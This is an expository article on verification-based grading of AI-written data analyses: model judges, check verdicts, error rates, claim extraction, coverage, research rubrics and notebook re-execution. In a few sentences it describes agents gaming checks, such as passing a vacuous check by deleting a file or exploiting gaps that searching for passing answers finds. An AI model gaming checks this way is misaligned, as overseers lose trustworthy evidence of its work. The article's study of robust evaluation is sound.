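# Verification-based judging of data analyses, scientific claims and partly checkable tasks

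## Judging by impression and judging by verification

A language-model judge is a large language model that grades work, most often the output of another language model. The judge receives the task, the work and grading instructions, sometimes with a rubric (a list of criteria), and returns a score, a ranking or a yes-or-no verdict. Developers adopted such judges because human grading is expensive and hard to scale.

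Benchmarks use judge scores to compare models. Data pipelines use them to filter answers. A model generates many candidates and the pipeline keeps those that score above a threshold, so the scores determine what a reader sees or what the next model trains on. Reinforcement learning uses the scores as rewards. A model produces several answers to a prompt, the judge scores each one, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Because nothing else in the procedure separates good answers from bad, training also reinforces whatever the judge rewards by mistake.

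Most judges grade by impression. They read the output without running or recomputing anything. For example, a report might contain the claim that a new delivery route cut the mean delivery time from 4.2 days to 3.6, when the whole improvement comes from the analyst's code dropping every parcel still in transit. The claim reads exactly as it would if the code were correct and the improvement real, and the sentences around it probably do too. A judge that sees only the text has to rely on how plausible the claim looks, and language models are good at producing plausible text.

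In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, every model gave highly relevant answers, but an answer's relevance had almost no correlation with its correctness (0.08). Across models the correlation was negative (−0.46). Relevance is only part of a reader's impression, and a judge that knows the law would do better than a relevance score. But judges have known weaknesses too. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, reports that strong judges agree with human preferences roughly 80% of the time, and lists biases towards longer answers, answers in a certain position and the judge's own writing. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) at RAND gave four judges the same answers with a changed layout, wording or length, and found none of the four reliable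 on every benchmark. They also planted rule violations in 16 transcripts of AI agents at work, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. The samples are small and the models date from 2025, so the exact rates will have changed.

Verification-based judging takes the score from checks that a program or an instrument carries out. For the delivery report, a program would load the parcel data and compute the two means. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, argues for programs because they return the same score every time, cost almost nothing to run, and cannot be flattered. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also recommends a program wherever one exists, arguing that judges are brittle and open to manipulation. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards takes its reward from signals that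 a program can compute, such as unit tests for code or an exact match for the answer to a maths problem.

### The parts of a check

Verification checks an output claim by claim, where a claim is one statement that can be true or false, or sound or unsound, on its own. Grading each claim keeps information that a single verdict loses. In an example from *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a response that meets two of three requirements scores 2/3 with an itemised verifier and 0 with a strict pass-or-fail one.

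A check takes a claim and returns a verdict, and it has four parts. The input is the claim and the material it is about, such as "the mean fell from 4.2 to 3.6 days" and the parcel table. The procedure is what the program does, which here is to select the parcels before and after the change and average each group. The oracle is whatever the check compares the claim with. The term comes from software testing, where it means any source of the correct output for a given input. An oracle may be a dataset, a simulator, an algebra system or a reference answer, and here it is the parcel table. The verdict is the result of the comparison, allowing for rounding.

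Any of the four parts can have a fault that doesn't show. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, describe a check meant to catch invented legal citations. Its search pattern was built from the same list of known cases that served as the oracle, so it did not match an invented case from an unfamiliar series of law reports. The check never looked at that case, and the document passed. The comparison and the list were both fine, but the input was missing the invented citation.

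### Pass, fail and inconclusive

Pass and fail are not enough as verdicts, because a check can end without showing anything about the claim. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), a study of AI agents that work at a command line, gives examples such as an unrelated missing tool, a malformed check, an infrastructure failure and a timeout. Testers in other fields reached the same conclusion long ago. ETSI's *ES 201 873-1* (2021), which defines a language for writing telecommunications tests, includes the verdict "inconc" beside pass and fail. One code example in the standard explains it as "further analysis is needed".

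A check can run correctly and still produce too little evidence for a verdict. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes an agent that must succeed at least 85% of the time and succeeds in 45 of 50 trials, or 90%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.79 to 0.96, which includes the threshold. *AgentAssay* returns a pass only when the whole interval is at or above the threshold and a fail only when the whole interval is below it, so this result is inconclusive. Doubling the trials at the same success rate narrows the interval to about 0.83 to 0.95, which still includes the threshold.

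A scorer that counts inconclusive checks as failures penalizes the author for problems with the checker. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026), a paper on models that write formal specifications for programs, re-examined old scores on the VERINA benchmark. One configuration had a pass rate of zero, but its results were 165 test harness errors and 24 unsupported cases, so the harness had not properly tested any of the outputs. A reader of the score table would have concluded that the model could not do the task. Counting inconclusive checks as failures does more damage in training, because the model loses reward for outputs that may be right and drifts towards whatever the harness can handle.

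Counting an inconclusive result as a pass does the opposite harm, which is harder to notice because people rarely investigate a pass. Bhardwaj and colleagues call the extreme case vacuity, where a check passes because the thing it tests is absent. For example, an empty file passes a check for "no invalid citations found". They found 47 such checks in their own catalogue of agent tasks, in code that had shipped and passed review, and they point out that an agent can pass such a check by deleting the file.

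Zhu and Chang (2026), in *A Verifier Can Leak the Answer*, argue that reporting failure where nothing was testable confuses lack of evidence with lack of capability, and that reporting success is worse. They tried to detect faults in a simulated agent that made decisions under changing demand and stock levels. Only 55 of 72 combinations of policy component and demand level had received enough visits for a meaningful test, and the other 17 were explicitly marked as abstentions.

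If a missing file yields "inconclusive" and that verdict carries no penalty, an author can avoid failing by leaving the file out. Bhardwaj and colleagues close this loophole by asking who was responsible for whatever is missing or broken. If the task required the author to produce a results table and there is none, the verdict is fail. If the checker's own database is down, the verdict is inconclusive. Responsibility has to be settled before the run, because afterwards a file that won't parse can look the same whoever broke it.

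### False accepts and false rejects

A wrong claim that passes a check is a false accept, and a right claim that fails is a false reject. The rates of these errors measure how good the check is, but a reader of a report wants to know how likely a claim that passed is to be right. That also depends on how often the author is right to begin with.

Suppose that 60% of an author's claims are right, that the check accepts 10% of wrong claims and rejects 5% of right ones, and that it always reaches a verdict. Out of 1,000 claims:

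| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| Wrong | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Total | 610 | 390 | 1,000 |

Of the 610 claims that pass, 570 are right, so the check raises a reader's confidence in a claim from 60% to about 93%. If a report has 20 independent claims and all of them passed, the chance that every one is right is (570/610)^20, or about 26%, so roughly three in four such reports contain at least one error. Halving the false accept rate to 5% raises the chance of a wholly correct report to about 50%, and cutting it to 1% raises the chance to 87%.

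The 26% estimate assumes that errors are independent, but in real reports they tend to cluster, as when one bad filter makes eight figures wrong. At the same 93% accuracy per claim, clustering means that more than 26% of reports are entirely correct and that the faulty ones have errors in many places.

Even with equally good checks, more of the answers that pass will be wrong if the author is wrong more often. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, ran the public tests that come with programming problems on programs written by a small model, Qwen3-4B. The tests caught 88% of the wrong programs on one problem set (TACO) and 91% on another (CodeContests). Yet 65% of the programs that passed on TACO were wrong, against 21% on CodeContests. The figures imply that about 94% of all the model's TACO programs were wrong, against about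 75% for CodeContests.

A judge can also make one kind of error much more often than the other. A program that fails a correct public test is certainly wrong, so the false-reject rate in these data is zero by construction, and a fail is much stronger evidence than a pass. A model judge can err mostly in the other direction, by rejecting right answers. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the authors used the official answers to re-grade GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes, then compared their grades with a model judge's. The judge accepted only 3% of the wrong answers (0.9 of 28.0 percentage points) but rejected 15% of the right ones (10.8 of 72.0), often because a correct answer was underspecified. Almost 99% of the answers it passed were right, but so were more than a quarter of those it failed. In an example from *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual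 Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a system answered a German trivia question with the correct species of dragon and quoted its source, but the judge gave it the lowest score, apparently because of an extra framing sentence.

Measured error rates can mislead too, because they depend on which errors the tester tried. Bhardwaj and colleagues planted 209 defects in finished work and, after repairing their checks, saw no false accepts. They then froze the checks and planted a new family of defects, and the checks accepted 23.3% of them. Searching for answers that pass has a similar but stronger effect, because it favors answers that exploit gaps in the checks.

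### What an oracle should be

A check's quality depends mostly on its oracle, and a good oracle has three properties. It is sound, meaning that it returns the correct answer to the question the claim addresses. It is practical to consult for every claim. It is also independent of the author's mistakes, so the error that produced a wrong claim does not also produce the value that confirms it.

Reference labels are unsound more often than their name suggests. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) examines a dataset for testing judges in which the official label gives a short, correct "no" 2 points and a long jumble of unrelated questions 4, so a judge that agreed with the label would be wrong. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) treats the perfect oracle as an unattainable ideal that human annotators and strong models only approximate.

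Cost determines how many claims get checked. Plesner and colleagues paid about $133 per 1,000 medical tasks to have Claude Opus 4.6 grade each criterion separately, and $0.45 per 1,000 to have Gemma 4 26B, an open model, grade up to three criteria at a time. A unit test costs almost nothing to run, but some program checks are expensive, such as re-running an analysis that needs a week of cluster time.

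A check can easily seem independent of the work it judges when it is not. Ding and colleagues review the usual remedies for a judge that favours text like its own. A panel of different models recovers some independence, to the extent that its members differ. Calibration, which attaches error bars to the judge's scores, recovers none. A signal that the author cannot write, such as an executable test or a held-out measurement, does recover it. Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish structural from statistical independence. They guarantee structural independence, meaning that the worker cannot alter the check, but the errors of worker and check may still be correlated. That risk grows when language models write both. For example, if a dataset codes missing ages as 999 and a model averages them in as real ages, a second program by the same model may well do the same, and the two results will agree.

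Software with unit tests comes closest to all three properties. Someone other than the author can write the expected outputs from a specification before the program exists, the tests run in seconds, and a program either returns the expected value or does not. But the tests cover only a sample of possible inputs, which is why between a fifth and two-thirds of the passing programs that Xu and colleagues examined were wrong.

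A data analysis has no such specification. Its question ("did the new route help?") does not determine which parcels to count or which months to compare, and often nobody knows the right answer in advance. Ding and colleagues describe how checking becomes harder from one field to the next. In machine learning, an outsider can in principle reproduce an experiment's result given the random seed, the data split and a log of the run, but of the 24 research systems they examined, 83% released code and only 38% released seeds or logs. In social science, a program can reproduce the published coefficient from a complete replication package, but the choice of controls may still be wrong. Scientific arguments are harder still to check, because there is usually nothing to execute that would test whether a proposed mechanism explains an observation.

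### Semi-verifiable tasks

Most reports that people actually want contain some of each. Suppose a city asks a model for a one-page report on whether new bicycle lanes reduced injuries, and supplies a table of accidents by street and year. A program can recount the injuries, recompute the percentage change and its confidence interval, and compare the chart with the table. It cannot decide whether the streets chosen for comparison are a fair control, whether the report gives enough weight to a mild winter, or whether the evidence justifies building more lanes. A task like this is semi-verifiable: a program can check some parts of the output and not others. (Plesner and colleagues use the word differently, for tasks that a model judge scores against a rubric.)

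Part of the remainder cannot be verified even in principle. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) classes a task as unverifiable when reasonable people would still disagree about the right output after receiving all the relevant facts, since any fixed checker must then contradict some of those people. Whether to build more lanes is partly such a question. The choice of control streets, by contrast, has better and worse answers, which a traffic engineer could defend, but no program contains those answers. The bicycle report can therefore pass every check a program can run and still mislead the city, so its score needs to be reported with its coverage, which is the share of the report's claims, weighted by importance, that received a pass or a fail.

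## Splitting a report into checkable claims and judgment calls

To work out a report's coverage, a judge needs a list of the report's claims. Because reports are written as prose, a language model usually writes that list. The judge won't check any claim the model leaves out, and will check something the author never wrote if the model garbles a claim.

Take a short report on a drug trial:

> The trial analysed 412 patients, after excluding 31 for non-adherence. Blood pressure fell by 6.2 mmHg (95% interval 3.1 to 9.3, p < 0.001). The exclusions do not bias the result. The drug lowers blood pressure, and the effect is clinically meaningful.

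Non-adherence means patients did not take the drug as prescribed, and mmHg (millimetres of mercury) is the usual unit of blood pressure. The passage contains six claims. Two are counts that a program can repeat in a second. The claim that the effect is clinically meaningful is mostly for doctors to judge.

### From prose to a list

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a Microsoft Research method that extracts claims from a text sentence by sentence. A language model first selects the sentences that contain something verifiable and trims away the rest. It then looks for ambiguous wording and checks whether readers, given the context, would agree on the right reading. If they would not, Claimify sets the sentence aside. Finally, the model splits each remaining sentence into claims that stand on their own and puts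 anything it inferred from the context in square brackets.

"Blood pressure fell by 6.2 mmHg" is ambiguous on its own. The fall might be relative to the start of the trial or to a placebo group, and the pressure might be systolic or diastolic. If the methods section specifies both, the extracted claim becomes "[Systolic] blood pressure fell by 6.2 mmHg [more in the drug group than in the placebo group]". A program given only the original sentence might compute the fall since the start of the trial, get 11 mmHg, and reject a correct claim. *VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026), a method for scoring answers to veterinary questions, supplies such context by showing the extracting model everything in the answer since the last heading.

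Claimify's selection step drops unverifiable statements, which suits fact-checking. A judge who wants to report coverage has to keep them in the total. Otherwise judgments such as "clinically meaningful" disappear from the list, and the report looks more thoroughly checked than it is.

Splitting a report into claims requires removing duplicates, since a result that appears in the abstract, the results section and the conclusion would otherwise count three times. Software often finds duplicates by similarity of wording, so it can mistake different claims for duplicates. In an example from *CREDENCE* (2026), "John Smith chaired the committee" and "John Smith approved the resolution" have a similarity of about 0.94, above the 0.92 at which the method flags a duplicate. The problem is worse for claims that differ only in a number. "Blood pressure fell by 6.2 mmHg" and "blood pressure fell by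 2.6 mmHg" are nearly the same string, and if both occur in one report, merging them hides an error from the judge.

### How often extraction goes wrong

Models extract claims from short answers fairly reliably. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim distorted its source, and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) inspected 50 sets of claims from medical answers and found 12 that split one fact into several, 8 that merged facts, and 3 that contained invented claims. In one of those 3, the answer had only mentioned ACE inhibitors, a class of blood-pressure drug, and the extractor added that they are preferable to another class for diabetic patients.

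Claim-extraction methods that rarely distort a text may still miss many of its claims. Metropolitansky and Larson ran four extraction methods, all using GPT-4o, on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. Between 89% and 99% of the extracted claims followed from the source text, but the methods captured only 56% to 92% of the verifiable details. The most faithful method, VeriScore, captured the fewest details, and the least faithful, DnD, captured the most. To test the effect of missing context, Metropolitansky and Larson also fact-checked each claim twice against web search results, once as extracted and once with all its context restored. The verdict changed for roughly one claim in eight. For another 7% to 10%, both versions passed, but the evidence for the extracted version did not support the full one.

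Extracting claims from long documents is much harder. *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (Kannan, Banafar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on the filings that companies publish before first selling shares to the public. Human annotators had marked 5,066 forward-looking claims in 50 filings. Recall, the share of those claims that a model found, ranged from 18% to 83%. Gemma 4 31B had the highest recall, but its precision, the share of extracted claims that matched a marked one, was only 16%. No model's precision exceeded 18%.

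Nine of the ten models were worst at finding claims about organisation and culture. Gemma found 92% of the claims about market opportunity but only 58% of those about organisation and culture. Claims about culture are probably the hardest for a program to check, so missing them shrinks the total number of claims and makes coverage look higher than it is.

The precision figures probably understate the quality of the extraction. *PaperTrail* (2026) reports a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.88 on biomedical text, but most of the unmatched claims were valid ones that the annotators had not listed. Kannan and colleagues counted only forward-looking claims, so some of their models' extra claims may also be real claims of another kind. Missed claims are harder to attribute to the annotations, and they occur in short texts too. *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026) tested a model on a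 sample of tweets about the US elections, and the model's list contained a full or partial match for only 190 of the 338 claims that annotators had written out (56%).

A second model can catch many bad claims. *Drift Inspector* (2026) extracts the contributions of research papers from their abstracts. Three of its authors labelled 180 claims, including 44 deliberately invalid ones. A judge model from a different vendor agreed with the majority label 94.5% of the time and flagged 43 of the 44 invalid claims. The most common faults were unsupported details and background information that the extractor had mistaken for a contribution. But a judge that reads only the extracted claims cannot detect omissions. To find them, the checker has to return to the text, as Metropolitansky and Larson did, and check for each detail whether any claim captures it.

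### How finely to split

Splitting a sentence into claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides into two claims, and that an extractor could go on to list "California exists" as another.

Splitting a report too little lets errors through. According to *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a model given a statement with several parts tends to accept it on evidence for only some of them. *MedRAGChecker* treats merged claims as mostly harmless, because a checker can still verify one if all its parts have support. Both can be right, since *MedRAGChecker*'s point assumes that the checker looks at every part.

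Splitting a report too finely loses the connections between its parts. For example, "The exclusions do not bias the result" could become "the trial excluded 31 patients" and "the result was 6.2 mmHg". Both statements are true, but they leave out the author's claim about bias. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) notes that if a claim is split wrongly, the overall verdict may be wrong even when every part is checked perfectly. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that finer splitting does not consistently improve verification, and that the effect depends on the verifier.

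Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), who write grading criteria at the data company Surge AI, stop splitting at the smallest meaningful unit in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*. In a data analysis, that unit is usually whatever a single check can settle. The 6.2 mmHg estimate, its interval and its p-value come from one fitted model, so they can stay together as one claim.

### Four conditions for a program check

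A program can settle a claim if four conditions hold:

1. A reader can extract a definite value or relation from the claim.
2. The data or object that the claim refers to is available.
3. There is a procedure for checking the claim that does not depend on the author.
4. The checker can state a tolerance before running the procedure.

A checkable claim states a definite value, such as "412 patients", or a definite relation, such as "the drug group's mean was lower than the placebo group's". "Adherence was generally good" states neither, so it is a judgment call. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, collected grading criteria from existing benchmarks and removed about 6% as ambiguous or unverifiable. Their example is a criterion that requires the "most up-to-date" information but gives no source or date to compare it with.

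Many claims that are definite enough to check can't be checked because data is missing. When Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, tried to match the claims in machine-written papers to the accompanying code, 92 of the 188 repositories lacked something essential, mostly a dataset or a trained model. They classed those as unverifiable, not inconsistent. Someone should confirm that the data really is missing, though. In *RECLAIM* (2026), where AI agents try to reproduce the central claims of machine-learning papers, a second reading of ten runs with the verdict "blocked" found only three genuine obstacles. In other cases the evidence does not exist yet, so Kannan and colleagues do not allow the label "not delivered" for a company's promise before its deadline, however precise the promise is.

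A check can easily depend on the analysis it is meant to test without anyone noticing. Suppose the only record of non-adherence in the trial is a column that the analyst filled in after seeing the results. A program that counts the marked rows will find 31 and confirm the claim, but the count only reproduces the analyst's own decision. Pill counts or pharmacy records, together with a rule from the trial protocol, would allow an independent check.

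How closely a number must match depends on where it comes from. A recomputed mean of 6.24 agrees with a reported 6.2, because the difference is rounding. A figure copied from a document has to match exactly. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims that a model had accepted and found 5 wrong. Two of the five gave the threshold for a heart-rhythm episode as 175 beats per minute, where the guideline has 170. An exact comparison would have caught both errors, which fall within a 5% tolerance.

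A program that compares a model's opinion with an expected answer does not verify the opinion. Suppose a developer asks a model whether a report handles missing data properly, and a program compares the model's "yes" with the expected "yes". The comparison itself is reliable, but the model has already made the judgment, so the result is wrong exactly as often as the model is. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which sends some grading criteria to programs and others to a judge, forbids this. Its example is the criterion that a response correctly describes a man as wearing a red hat and standing to the left of a bicycle. Someone could rewrite this as true-or-false and hand it to a program, but the paper's rule is that a program should check a value extracted from the response, never the extractor's judgment.

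As a rough test, a claim is checkable if someone who knows nothing about the subject could extract the information needed to check it. That person could copy out a number such as "412" but couldn't decide whether missing data was handled properly. Many yes-or-no questions pass the test after rewording. For example, "Did the investigators register the trial before enrolling patients?" can be reworded to ask for the registration date and the date the first patient enrolled, which the program then compares.

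### Routing the trial report

Suppose the checker has the records of all 443 patients in the trial, 222 in the drug group and 221 in the placebo group, including the 31 that the analysis left out. Each claim also needs a weight for its importance. Kartáč and colleagues rate each claim from 1 to 5 for the harm that would follow if it were wrong and someone acted on it. The rating ignores whether the claim is actually wrong. Their formula raises the rating to the power 2.426, so that when all five levels are equally common, level-5 claims carry half the total weight. The simpler weights below follow the same idea.

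| Claim | Weight | What a program can do | What is left for a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial analysed 412 patients | 1 | Count the patients in the analysis | Nothing |
| It excluded 31 for non-adherence | 1 | Apply the protocol's rule to the pill counts | Nothing |
| Blood pressure fell 6.2 mmHg (3.1 to 9.3, p < 0.001) | 3 | Refit the model and compare all the figures | Nothing |
| The exclusions do not bias the result | 2 | Rerun the analysis with all 443 patients | Whether the rerun settles the matter |
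| The drug lowers blood pressure | 4 | Supply the results above | Whether the trial's design supports a causal claim |
| The effect is clinically meaningful | 3 | Nothing, unless the protocol set a threshold | Whether a fall of this size matters to patients |

With these weights, the formula for coverage is:

coverage = Σ wᵢdᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of claim i, and dᵢ is 1 if a check returned a pass or a fail and 0 if it was inconclusive or no check existed. A judge's opinion does not count towards it. The counts and the refitted model settle 5 of the 14 units of weight, or 36%. Without weights, three claims out of six would give 50%, because the claims that matter most are the ones a program cannot settle.

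The claim about bias is partly checkable. A program can test a narrower claim, for example that including the 31 patients changes the estimate by less than 0.5 mmHg. Suppose all 31 were in the drug group and on average did no better than patients on placebo. The estimate then falls from 6.2 to 6.2 × 191/222, or about 5.3 mmHg, and the narrower claim fails. It would have passed with a tolerance of 1 mmHg, so someone has to choose the tolerance before seeing the result.

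Neither verdict fully settles the original claim. The analysis without the 31 patients estimates the effect of taking the drug, and the rerun estimates the effect of prescribing it, so the two can differ for good reasons. A small difference isn't conclusive either, because some of the excluded patients may have left the trial early and have no final measurement. So the narrower claim might take half of the original's weight, which brings coverage to 6/14, or 43%, whether the claim passes or fails.

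A threshold in the protocol would let the program check whether the fall was "clinically meaningful". If the investigators had named 3 mmHg in advance as the smallest worthwhile fall, the whole interval would be above it, the claim would pass, and coverage would rise to 9/14, or 64%. A threshold of 5 mmHg would lie inside the interval, so the result would be inconclusive. In both cases, the investigators would make the clinical judgment when writing the protocol, and the program would only apply it.

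Coverage also depends on how finely the extractor splits claims. If every claim had the same weight and the extractor listed the 6.2 mmHg, the interval and the p-value separately, coverage would rise from 3/6 (50%) to 5/8 (63%) with no additional checking. A judge can prevent this by assigning a weight to the whole claim first, then dividing that weight among the parts.

Two judges can check the same claim, and their disagreements may be a good way to choose claims for a person to read. In the cardiology study, the experts found errors in 27.3% of the accepted claims that a second judge had disputed, compared with 2.2% of those picked at random. These rates are rough because they come from only five errors.

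### Rubrics for research tasks

Coverage misses omissions because the list of claims comes from the report itself. If the trial report never mentions side effects, it isn't penalized for leaving them out. One answer is to check in both directions. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) splits a model's conclusion into facts and checks each against a published systematic review, then splits the review authors' conclusion into facts and looks for each in the model's text. *Beyond Precision* (2026) adds weights to the second direction, so that missing an important fact is penalized more than missing a detail. *SimulRAG*, by Xu, Chinazzi and colleagues (2025), checks only in the first direction. It splits long scientific answers into atomic claims and tests those within a simulator's range against the simulator.

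A rubric works entirely from the reference side, since its author decides in advance what a good output must contain. The best-known rubrics for research tasks come from *PaperBench* (2025), a benchmark in which AI agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each rubric is a tree that divides the replication into its main results, then divides those into finer requirements until it reaches leaves, which are specific enough to grade one at a time. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves, or about 416 per paper. The benchmark's creators wrote each tree with one of the original authors of the paper being replicated, which took several weeks per paper.

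A judge grades only the leaves, and each parent's score is the average of its children's scores, weighted by their relative importance. If a branch has weight 2 where the branches at its level add up to 5, and one of its leaves has weight 1 where the leaves add up to 4, that leaf determines 2/5 × 1/4, or 10%, of the total score. Splitting the leaf into three smaller ones divides the same 10% among them, whereas splitting a claim in a flat list of equally weighted claims increases its share of the score.

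Leaf grades let an agent earn partial credit for an incomplete replication, whereas older replication studies gave a single verdict of success or failure. But in PaperBench a model judge assigns the grades, so the grade for a leaf that requires a matching result is only as reliable as that judge. Later benchmarks changed the grading in several ways. For each task in *PRBench* (2026), which covers physics, experts reproduced the paper, and the rubric includes the expected numerical outputs. In *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), the evaluators delete the agent's outputs, rerun its code from a clean state and grade the new outputs, using a model only for requirements that need scientific interpretation. *ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026) compares the claims that a system reports as attained with those that the grader judges met, and gives zero to items that rely on leaked or fabricated evidence.

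Model judges handle individual rubric items quite well. Peng and colleagues tested 18 models on 2,458 outputs, each paired with one rubric item and a human label. On research reports the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 94.7% (the average of its accuracy on satisfied and on unsatisfied items), and on transcripts of coding agents the best, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4%. The human annotators were about as accurate, scoring 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels. The judges typically erred by accepting partial evidence as full satisfaction or adding requirements that the item did not contain. Asking about several items in one call saved money, but on the coding transcripts every model tested this way lost accuracy once a call held four or five items, often by ten points or more.

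Some of the remaining difficulty comes from how items are worded. Mehta and colleagues put the correct answer into each factual item, so the judge can compare the response with it instead of relying on memory. They also test every item by editing a response until the correct verdict changes, then confirming that the judge's verdict changes too. An item that required a poem to avoid alliteration failed this test because the judge counted "his heart" as alliteration.

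A rubric score totaled over many items is easier to earn than a correct final result. In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026), the average rubric score was above zero for 725 of 770 runs, while strict grading of the final answer gave few runs any credit. Runs with very high rubric scores were more likely to have the right answer, but small or moderate differences in score did not reliably indicate scientific quality.

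## Re-running analyses and notebooks

Most numbers in a data analysis come from a script, so the most direct way to check them is to run the author's code again on the same data and compare the output with the report. This is called re-execution. For the trial report, a checker would run the analyst's code and look for 412 patients, a fall of 6.2 mmHg and an interval from 3.1 to 9.3.

### How a rerun works

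The checker first rebuilds the environment by installing the programming language and every package the code uses, in the author's versions where possible. Samuel and Mietchen (2024), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, automated this step with a program that read the Python version from each file, created a fresh environment with that version, and installed the packages listed in the repository. Versions matter even when the code runs, because a newer release of a package can change a default setting and make the same script return a different number without any warning.

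The next step, fetching the data, often fails. The code may point to a folder on the author's computer, or the data may be private. Sometimes a file is present but useless. Shen and colleagues found one that was named as a trained model but contained a web page. Dral, Nawaz and Ullah (2026) surveyed 61 AI systems for computational chemistry in *Science Done on a Machine by a Machine* and report that several cannot run as published because of a missing module, a disabled starting point or a file path specific to the author's machine.

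The run has to start in a new process, with the author's saved results deleted. Otherwise the script may load an old results file and appear to reproduce numbers it never computed. The checker saves the outputs along with the commands and settings that produced them, so that a person can trace each verdict to its source. Some scripts only print their results on the screen. In *PaperRepro* (Cui, 2026), AI agents edit the code so that it records each reproduced result as explicit evidence for a later judging stage.

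Finally, the checker matches each reported number to an output, within a tolerance. Code that uses no randomness should return the same number every time, so rounding is usually the only allowance it needs. Many analyses do use random numbers, and the seed, the number that starts the random generator, then affects the result. Suppose the trial's analyst had tested the drug by shuffling the group labels 1,000 times and counting how often chance alone gave as large a difference. If the exact p-value is 0.04, the standard error of the estimate is

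√(0.04 × 0.96 / 1000) ≈ 0.006

and about 95% of reruns with different seeds will give a value between 0.028 and 0.052. Some of them will cross the usual 0.05 threshold, though nobody has made a mistake. If the author recorded the seed, the checker can reuse it and expect an exact match. If not, it can run the code several times and set the tolerance from the spread. Trying other seeds is worthwhile even when the original is available, because it exposes a result that depends on a lucky one.

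### Notebooks and hidden state

Many analysts work in Jupyter notebooks, documents that mix text, blocks of code called cells, and the output of each cell. The analyst can run cells in any order and any number of times, and values stay in memory between runs. The code on the page may therefore differ from the code that produced the results, a problem known as hidden state.

A notebook cell might add a 2 mmHg correction to one clinic's readings. If the analyst runs it twice, the results include a 4 mmHg correction, while the notebook shows 2 mmHg. Or the analyst might define the list of excluded patients in one cell and later delete that cell. The list stays in memory, so the notebook still works for the analyst, but a fresh run stops at the first line that uses the list.

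Pimentel, Murta and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks*, measured how common the warning signs of hidden state are. Jupyter numbers each cell as it runs, so the saved numbers record the order in which cells ran. Among 912,343 notebooks with a clear order, 36% had cells that ran out of sequence. About 77% had a gap in the numbering, which means the analyst had rerun or removed a cell. A gap doesn't prove that hidden state changed the results, since the missing run may have done nothing important.

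They then tried to run 863,878 Python notebooks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and compared the outputs with the saved ones. Samuel and Mietchen did the same for notebooks linked to papers in PubMed Central, a library of biomedical research. Of 27,271 notebooks from 3,467 publications, they tried to run the 15,817 that were written in Python and declared their packages.

| | Pimentel and colleagues | Samuel and Mietchen |
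|---|---|---|
| Notebooks attempted | 863,878 | 15,817 |
| Environment ready | 788,813 | 10,388 |
| Ran without errors | 208,323 (24.1%) | 1,203 (7.6%) |
| Gave the same results | 34,836 (4.0%) | 879 (5.6%) |

Most of these failures don't show whether the results were right. In the GitHub study, 29% of runs stopped because of a missing package, 15% because the code used an undefined name, and 13% because of a missing or unreadable file. Those runs are inconclusive in this report's terms. Listing the required packages did not reliably prevent import errors, because many lists were incomplete. Import errors stopped 45% of the notebooks that came with a list and 31% of those without one, which ran in an environment with common scientific packages preinstalled.

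The 4% figure also depends on how the researchers ran the notebooks. In a forum thread with the same title as the paper, *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks*, a commenter objected that the researchers had run the cells in the recorded order instead of restarting and running from top to bottom. The commenter also called their definition of "same" strict. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that the order may have lowered the rate. For an automatic judge, the low rate mostly limits coverage, because re-running ordinary notebooks without repairs would settle very few claims.

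An agent can check a replication package for missing pieces before running anything. *An Agentic Approach Towards Replication Package Quality Evaluation* (Amougou Mbida and Angermeir, 2026) condenses 380 published requirements into 51 criteria, 31 of which its agent can check by inspecting the files. The agent agreed with the researchers' own assessment on 75.4% of criteria, but they tested it on only five packages, all of which they already knew.

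### How much an auditor may repair

Published code often fails on another computer, so an auditor who allows no edits will return "inconclusive" most of the time. But if the auditor allows any edit, it may end up testing its own analysis. Correcting a folder path or installing a missing package doesn't change the analysis. But suppose the trial script crashes because 12 patients have a blank final reading. Deleting those patients makes the script run, but on only 400 people. If the estimate still rounds to 6.2, the auditor may record a pass for an analysis that the author never did.

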